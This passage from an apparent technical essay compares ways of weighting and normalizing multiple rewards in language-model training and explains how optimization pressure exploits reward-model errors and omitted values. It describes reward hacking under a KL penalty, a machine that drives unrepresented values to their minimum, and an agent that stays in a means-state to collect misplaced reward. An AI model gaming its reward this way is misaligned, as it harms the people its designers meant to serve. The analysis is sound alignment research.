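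| Tool use, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, answers over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| CodeContests, programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO did at least as well as GRPO on every row, so the comparison holds however one weighs the measures, but it gives little evidence about which weights are right. GDPO's improvement on both measures shows that GRPO had stopped short of the Pareto frontier, where a change of weights can improve one measure only at the expense of another. The weights do matter when comparing AIME results before and after training, because the model's accuracy fell by 2.3 points in exchange for bringing nearly all its answers within the limit.

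Changing the weights had surprisingly little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed it. They attribute the small effect to the model learning to keep to the length limit first, whatever the weights, because this is easier than solving the problem.

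Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the length weight then increased that share steadily, as a designer would expect. Stating more exactly what the designer wanted thus improved accuracy more than replacing GRPO with GDPO did.

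### Rewards that are nearly satisfied

Normalizing each reward separately can also give too much influence to a reward that the model almost always earns. Suppose 15 of 16 answers keep to the length limit and 8 are correct. The standard deviations are then 0.24 for length and 0.5 for correctness. With equal nominal weights, GDPO makes keeping to the limit worth about twice as much as being right, because so few answers break it. Equalizing variances likewise gives more influence to moral prohibitions that are rarely broken.

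Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore multiply each weight by the share of the reward's range that the model has yet to achieve. If the whole batch resembles this group, the factors are 1/16 for length and 1/2 for correctness, which makes being right worth nearly four times as much as keeping to the limit. An extra setting controls the strength of the adjustment. Their method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths tests, with one training run per configuration.

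The adjustment shifts weight toward the rewards that seem to have the most room to improve, which may not be the ones where improvement matters most. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not be able to achieve the rest of a reward. A reward that the model cannot raise would keep most of its weight.

### Later tests disagree

Designers have adopted GDPO quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a setting for it in TRL, a popular training library. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on people's preferences and on a checklist of what each picture should contain. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO improved both. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses similar normalization but adds a veto for images that exploit a reward.

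*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a method that counted the other rewards only if the answer was correct. One run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence about the weights. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a very small standard deviation can magnify noise in GRPO. If the spread of a prompt's rewards is a tenth as large, the paper's lower bound on the noise is a hundred times as high, other things equal.

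The sharpest dispute comes from Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) in *DVAO*. They trained two models on maths problems, with rewards for accuracy and for keeping to a length limit. At least 96 per cent of each trained model's answers met the limit, but accuracy varied widely.

| Method | Accuracy, 4-billion model | Accuracy, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Add the raw rewards, then normalize | 39.0% | 46.3% |
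| Normalize each reward, then add | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

GDPO left both models much worse than they started. The third row is GDPO without the final rescaling across the batch, so separate normalization alone can't explain the collapse. On tool use, GDPO beat adding the raw rewards by nearly 2 points for both models tested. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the task, and perhaps on training details.

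DVAO normalizes each reward separately, then multiplies its weight by the reward's standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to rewards with a stronger learning signal. In their formula, however, the multiplication cancels the normalization's division, which restores the designer's weights on the raw scores and changes only the size of the update. They also assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which already puts the rewards on comparable scales, much as giving them equal ranges would.

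Hu and colleagues tested GDPO on programming with seven rewards. Averaged over four tests, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. Their method, CorrGRPO, beat both at every size and led GRPO by 4.2 points at 7 billion. Like DVAO, it keeps the designer's relative weights and changes only what the total is divided by. If scores can rise this much while the relative weights stay the same, higher scores are poor evidence that a method has found better weights.

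In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) explain most clearly why it matters what the designer's weights apply to. GRPO already follows the weights if they apply to raw scores, but the method has to change if they apply to something else, such as what remains of each reward after removing its overlap with the others. Olaleye and colleagues prefer the second reading because otherwise a model that earns two overlapping rewards gets credit for their common part twice. Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlations between rewards before applying the weights.

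This can make a weight negative. In one maths experiment, the correctness and format rewards had a correlation of 0.98 and nominal weights of 1 and 0.3. WAS-PO changed the weights to 2.94 and -2.01, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. A rule that ranks a badly formatted answer above an equally correct, well-formatted one violates the Pareto condition. On tool use with three rewards, WAS-PO achieved 3.8 per cent more reward in training than GDPO, but was no more accurate on new problems.

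Applied to the four maths answers, with this group as the whole batch, the methods imply very different exchange rates.

| Method | Brevity points per correct answer | Answers made more likely | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 3 and 4 | Follows the designer's weights on raw scores |
| DVAO | 3 | 3 and 4 | Steadier updates and better scores |
| CorrGRPO | 3 | 3 and 4 | Update size adapts to correlations; better scores |
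| MO-GRPO | 6.3 | 2 and 4 | No reward should dominate |
| WAS-PO | 7.4 | 2 and 4 | Overlap should not count twice |
| GDPO | 19 | 1 and 2 | Finer distinctions and better scores |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues' method | 19 | 1 and 2 | Effort should go where rewards can still rise |

The last two agree only because the model has achieved half of each reward. A designer who knew how many points of brevity a correct answer was worth could set the weights in GRPO directly from that number, without using any of the others.

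### A sum that means "good on all counts"

The earlier *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) aims for answers that are good in every respect, for example both helpful and harmless. An answer counts as good in one respect if people would prefer it in that respect to a chosen reference answer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability p of that preference from the difference between the two answers' rewards. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the method replaces each reward with log p and adds the results.

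Their example compares a balanced answer with a lopsided one. The table measures raw scores from the reference answers.

| Answer | Probability helpful | Probability harmless | Sum of raw scores | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The two answers have the same sum of raw scores, because the lopsided answer's very high score for harmlessness makes up for its poor one for helpfulness. The transformed sum favours the balanced answer. A small rise in a raw score adds 1 − p times as much to the transformed sum, so helpfulness has 55 times the weight of harmlessness for the lopsided answer, while the weights are equal for the balanced answer. The weights depend on where the solution lies, as in Nash bargaining, which also maximizes a product.

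The transform also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. At a standard training setting, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes that answer about 10 times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely after the transform. This weakens the incentive to reach very high scores, where a reward model is least reliable.

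Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. As a baseline they used a weighted sum of the raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. According to a separate reward model, the transformed sum more often produced answers that beat the untrained model's median answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 answers, so the gain did not depend on how training used the rewards. The test measured success at the goal from which they had derived the method, so it supports the derivation but does not show that the method suits a designer with a different goal, such as one who would accept a little harm for a lot of help.

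They justify their way of combining rewards more fully than the GRPO papers do, deriving it from a stated aim and an explicit assumption of independence. They leave out weights on the transformed rewards, which they say would have no clear motivation, and balance the rewards through the reference answers instead. A lower reference for one reward makes it easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other. When the best baseline put 0.6 of the weight on helpfulness, they raised the helpfulness reference from the untrained model's median score to its 75th percentile.

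The choice of reference can reverse the result, as the choice of disagreement point can in bargaining. If the designer lowered the helpfulness reference by 4 points, the balanced answer would have a 99.8 per cent chance of counting as helpful and the lopsided one 97.8 per cent. The lopsided answer would then win, because it would have a 97 per cent chance of being good on both counts, compared with 90 per cent for the balanced answer.

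## How the choice of weights changes behaviour under strong optimization

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum makes the same choice under most changes in its weights. In the running example, D has the highest total at every exchange rate above 5/12, so the agent chooses D at a rate of 0.5 and at a rate of 50. Near a threshold, though, a small change in the rate can change the choice. Moving from equal ranges to equal variances raises the rate only from 0.150 to 0.182, but this crosses the threshold of 1/6, so the agent chooses B instead of A.

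Such differences can matter much more under *strong optimization*, which means choosing the very highest-scoring option from a very large set.

### Why the choice jumps

At a rate of 1/6, A and B both total 20. Just below that rate, the agent chooses A and gets 20 units of R and none of W. Just above it, the agent chooses B and gets 18 units of R and 12 of W. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the normalized total changes continuously with the credences and scores, but the best policy typically does not.

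By the standard of the weighted sum, a jump near the threshold costs little. If the correct rate is 0.150 and the agent uses 0.182, it picks B, which totals 19.8 instead of 20. More generally, suppose x is the best option at the correct rate λ, but the agent uses λ′ and picks y. Its loss, in units of R, is at most

|λ − λ′| × |W(x) − W(y)|.

This holds because y is at least as good as x at the rate λ′, and the change of rate alters the difference between their totals by at most this amount.

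A small error in the rate therefore loses little value when the options have similar W scores, but a very large set is more likely to contain options whose W scores differ greatly. Suppose one option scores a million on R and zero on W, and another scores zero on R and six million on W. The threshold is still 1/6. But if the correct rate is 0.150, using 0.182 selects the second option and loses the equivalent of 100,000 units of R, which is a tenth of the best total instead of a hundredth.

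An agent that merely picks better options with higher probability doesn't jump. It might, for example, pick each option with probability proportional to e^(k × total), where k measures how strongly the agent optimizes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent a Boltzmann optimizer. For the five options in the example, it picks A with these probabilities.

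| k | Rate of 0.150 | Rate of 0.182 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 48% | 37% |
| 10 | 88% | 14% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With k at 0.1, the agent's normalization hardly matters, but at a rate of 0.150 the agent also picks the disastrous E about once in 160 choices. As k grows, the mistakes disappear and the jump returns.

### Dividing resources

The shape of the Pareto frontier also affects how much a small change in the weights matters. Suppose an agent can divide one unit of resources between two values, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each value rises in proportion to what the agent spends on it, the agent should spend everything on the first, because spending there adds more to the weighted sum.

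If each value instead rises with the square root of the spending, the agent should divide the budget so that the last unit spent on each adds the same weighted value. If s is the first value's share, this means 0.6/√s = 0.4/√(1 − s), so s is about 69 per cent. With logarithmic returns the condition is 0.6/s = 0.4/(1 − s), and the share equals the weight. The table gives the first value's share for several weights.

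| Weight on the first value | Linear returns | Spending to the power 0.9 | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% | 40% | 48% | 49% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 60% | 52% | 51% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 98% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 100% | almost 100% | 99% | 90% |

With linear returns the frontier is a straight line, and the agent's choice jumps from one end to the other as the weight passes one half. Diminishing returns bend the frontier outward, so the best division changes gradually. The frontier in the running example has straight edges, which cause jumps, and bends outward at corners, where the choice stays between jumps.

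### Armstrong's defence of extreme choices

In the 2019 forum post *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong argues that an agent can be right to give everything to the value with a weight of 0.51. This behaviour looks like an example of the danger described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In one example, a robot moves along three squares. One reward function gives it a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right square. The robot has credence 50.1 per cent in the first, so it goes left and stays there forever. Although this seems unfair to the second function, a robot that follows the more probable function has an expected score of half a point per turn on each function before the credences are known, if each is equally likely to have the higher credence. A robot that shuttles between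 the two ends spends half its turns in the middle and scores only a quarter of a point per turn on each function. Longer stays at each end bring this close to half a point but never above it.

The argument is sound for this robot, but it relies on a straight frontier. In the running example, suppose a coin toss decides whether R or W gets credence 0.6, and the agent gives both functions equal ranges over the frontier. The agent then picks D when W has the higher credence and B when R does. On average, this achieves 45 per cent of R's range and 60 per cent of W's. A fixed lottery that gives D with probability 0.35 and C otherwise would achieve 49 and 61 per cent. Before the coin toss, the lottery therefore has a higher expected value under both functions than maximizing the weighted sum.

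The result changes if the credences are evidence about which function is correct. If the correct function gets credence 0.6 in 60 per cent of cases, maximizing the weighted sum achieves 54 per cent of R's range when R is correct and 68 per cent of W's range when W is correct. No fixed lottery does as well for both. The defence of extreme choices is therefore stronger when the credences are good evidence, but Armstrong expects them to be poor evidence in the cases people worry about. The correct reward function is probably complicated, and a learning process that favours simple functions will give it too little probability or leave it out.

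Armstrong also requires the agent to normalize the functions and to represent any diminishing returns. He gives an example in which the robot's nth return to a square earns roughly 1/(log n + 1) points. The robot then visits both squares infinitely often, however small its credence in one function, but a small credence can greatly delay its first visit to the second square. The robot spends about 3,000 turns on the first square before leaving if its credences are 0.9 and 0.1, and more than 10⁴² turns if they are 0.99 and 0.01.

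Functions whose returns diminish slowly can dominate the average, as a commenter under the post worried. Suppose an agent divides a budget between two equally weighted functions, one worth √x for spending of x and the other worth log(1 + y) for spending of y. The logarithmic function gets 46 per cent of a budget of 1, 17 per cent of a budget of 100 and 2 per cent of a budget of 10,000. Armstrong replied that the agent should renormalize. Scaling the two functions to have equal ranges would raise the logarithmic function's share of the largest budget from 2 to nearly 20 per cent, though its share would still fall as the budget grows.

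### Equal variances with unequal tails

Two functions can have the same variance but very different extremes. Suppose both have scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but one function's scores follow a normal distribution and the other's follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, which is slower than the normal distribution's.

| Share of options above the score | Normal | Laplace |
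|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 9.3 |

As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, fewer than 1 per cent of normally distributed scores above 4 are also above 5. For this Laplace distribution, the figure is 24 per cent. Because extreme scores are so rare under a normal distribution, an agent that adds two value functions with normally distributed scores and looks for a very high total tends to find options that do fairly well on both.

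If one function is Laplace, most of a high total comes from that function. Suppose the scores are independent and the weights equal. Among options with a high total t, the probability that the normal function contributes x is proportional to

e^(−x²/2) × e^(−√2 × (t − x)).

This is a bell curve centred on √2 (about 1.4) for every value of t. The next table gives the average scores of an option whose total is just high enough to put it in the top group.

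| Top group | Two normal functions | Normal and Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1.4 and 2.1 |
| 1 in a million | 3.4 and 3.4 | 1.4 and 8.6 |

Searching more options adds almost nothing to the normal function's score. Doubling its weight would double the limit on that score to 2.8, but no fixed weight removes the limit. With equal variances, the two functions have similar influence on ordinary choices but very unequal influence on extreme ones. Equalizing their scores at the one-in-a-million level, which is similar to equalizing their ranges, would nearly double the normal function's weight. But the right adjustment depends on how many options the agent searches.

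### Errors with heavy tails

An error in a reward model acts like an extra candidate value function that nobody endorsed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error, and ask what happens to V as training raises U. Developers usually limit training with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's behaviour has moved from the original model's.

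If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, the penalty may not help. Suppose an answer with a mistaken reward of one million appears once in a billion answers. Making it appear once in 10,000 raises the average reward by about 100 and the divergence by only about 0.001. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can gain unlimited reward in this way while V stays no higher than before training. V instead grows without limit as developers relax the penalty if the error and V are independent, both have lighter tails, and V has no upper limit.

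The two reward models they tested, one of them on 16,000 answers from a language model, appeared to have light-tailed scores. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

A simpler way to optimize is *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy tails, the reward from best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N. Best-of-N therefore avoids the worst failures that a KL penalty allows, in which a tiny change in behaviour yields unlimited reward.

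*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives how best-of-N affects the true value when that value has an upper limit and the error is independent of the true value. With normal errors, the true value rises towards its maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors it levels off, for the same reason that the normal function's score does in the table above. With heavier tails it eventually falls back to the average for a randomly chosen answer. Simulations with N up to 512 agreed, but some heavy tails were too mild to cause a decline by then, so a test with few options can't rule out a decline in a much larger search.

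Gui and colleagues found that such declines were rare in public data from several subjects and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test, they showed a reward model the answers to maths problems without the questions. Accuracy then peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, and by N = 256 it had fallen 6 percentage points from its peak.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found more cause for concern. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, using six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more widely spread scores. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

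N = e^(d² / 2g²),

where d is the difference between the averages and g the difference between the standard deviations. With d at 1 and g at 0.5, this happens at about 7 answers. With g at 0.25, it takes about 3,000. The public data that Gui and colleagues used had only 32 answers per prompt, so the two findings are compatible. A decline that is rare among 32 answers may be common among thousands.

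### Values with the wrong weight or none

Leaving a value out of the sum gives it a weight of zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine whose objective covers only some of the things a person cares about. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted value ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a value in its objective.

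Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. Suppose no score can fall below zero. If the objective omits diversity and well-being, the system scores zero on both and 7.1 on each of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Including them at half their proper weight raises the total to 19.0, and including them at a tenth raises it to 15.5. On this rounded frontier, even a large error in the weights does less damage than leaving the values out.

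Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, with diminishing returns and some technical assumptions, the loss has no limit if an omitted value can fall far enough. Further gains in the included values are worth less and less, while each further loss of an omitted value matters at least as much as the last. So diminishing returns make an agent less sensitive to moderate errors in its weights but can make a weight of zero more dangerous.

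In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the result doesn't show that optimization will make things worse, since omitted values may only be able to drop a little. In Neth's example, someone cares equally about happiness and beauty, but the machine maximizes only happiness. It reaches a total of about 4.25, which is an improvement if both values start at 2 but a loss if both start at 3. The theorem's conditions also exclude any utility function with a lowest possible value. Neth proposes a different condition, under which optimization is harmful if some omitted value is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that value at its minimum would be worse than the present one. This seems a better guide, because people can often judge whether the condition holds without knowing the full value function.

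Cross and colleagues consider machines whose objectives include every relevant value but get the trade-offs between them wrong. Each objective must rise whenever one value rises while the others stay the same. They prove that for any point on the Pareto frontier, some such objective drives the machine towards it. A restaurant's machine whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction could therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely. The objectives need not be weighted sums, so they can also lead to compromises that maximizing a weighted sum would never produce. They stress that they prove only that such objectives exist, and do not estimate how often training would produce them.

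A small misplaced reward can sometimes be enough to stop a machine from pursuing its goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a machine earns a large reward for reaching a goal but must then wait a long time before it can reach it again. Suppose each round takes 100 steps, and the designer mistakenly attaches a twentieth of the goal's reward to a state that is only a means to it. The machine never pursues the goal, because it earns five times as much by staying in that state and collecting the smaller reward at every step.

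### Saturation and weaker optimization

One response is to use *saturating* value functions, which stop rising, or nearly stop, above some level. If the agent in the running example counts no more than 24 units of W, D loses its advantage over C, and the agent keeps its commitments at any exchange rate. Language model training uses the same idea to limit very high rewards.

However, the cap would also make the agent indifferent between C and an option with 15 units of R and 60 of W, which violates the Pareto condition. Somebody also has to decide that 24 units of welfare are enough, which is no easier than choosing a weight. Saturation doesn't restore omitted values either. Neth shows that a machine that maximizes only happiness can do the same damage when the true value function has upper and lower limits.

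Kwa and colleagues recommend light-tailed or limited rewards for each outcome. If designers instead limit only the benefit from a high *average* reward, training can reach that limit through rare, extreme errors without improving the model's ordinary answers.

Another response is to optimize less. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues recommend exploring, picks at random from the top fraction of options. With the top two of the five options, the agent in the example picks A or B with equal probability whether the weight is 0.150 or 0.182, so the choice between equal ranges and equal variances makes no difference. A quantilizer also limits the chance of rare disasters. If one option in a million is a disaster that the agent mistakenly scores highly, a maximizer might choose it every time, but an agent that picks from the top 1 per cent will choose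 it at most once in 10,000 times.

Weak optimization wastes some of the benefit of a good value function. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength of selection to each prompt. Its method behaves more like best-of-N when few answers score near the top, and selects more cautiously when many do. It did better than methods with a fixed level of caution across tests of maths, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

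Neth suggests stopping whenever things start to get worse and then looking for a better objective. People would need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but the machine would have to let them switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that someone who guards against the worst thing their machine could do should switch it off immediately, so that much caution leaves nothing to gain.

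### Acting on an interval of weights

The agent could also use an interval of acceptable exchange rates instead of a single rate, and prefer one option to another only if the first ranks higher at every rate in the interval. With an interval from 0.26 to 0.40, C is best throughout. With an interval from 0.150 to 0.182, the agent can rule out C, D and E, but not A or B, because A ranks higher at some of these rates and B at others.

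Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have this kind of incomplete ranking. He cites population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several attractive principles at once. Together, the principles require a circle of populations in which each is at least as good as the next, and at least one is strictly better than the next. Eckersley proves that an agent can escape such a circle by leaving comparisons undecided, but must leave at least two undecided.

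Alternatively, the agent could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the circle's n steps, so the probabilities of violating each step add up to at least 1. At least one step therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which means at least 25 per cent if there are four steps.

These theorems support Eckersley's broader point that a precise ranking can conceal an unresolved conflict between principles. They don't show that R and W lack a correct exchange rate, since a weighted sum of the two produces no circle at any positive rate. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others unless the others threatened many objectives at once. Uncertainty about weights alone gives little reason to expect this. More resources could serve both commitments and welfare, so taking them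 might be the better choice at every rate in the interval.

An agent with an incomplete ranking still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do more research, but he admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing can also violate the principles that made the agent hesitate. Suppose doing nothing scores 10 on R and 0 on W, as in the section on bargaining. An agent that does nothing because it can't decide between A and B then gets less than either would have given it, at every exchange rate. If its interval runs from 0.150 to 0.182, it loses at most 0.2 units of R by picking A or B arbitrarily, and at least 10 by doing nothing.

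The agent can also go wrong over a series of choices in which neither option is clearly better. It could swap B for A, then swap A for an option with 17.9 units of R and 12 of W. That last option scores lower than B on R and no higher on W. To avoid this, the agent would have to remember what it had given up.

When the interval is wide, the agent could choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. For rates between 0.15 and 0.5, C falls short by at most 3 units of R, compared with 6 for B, 10 for A and 11 for D, so the agent would choose C. But if the interval extends to 2, C could fall short by 57 units and D still by only 11, so the agent should choose D.
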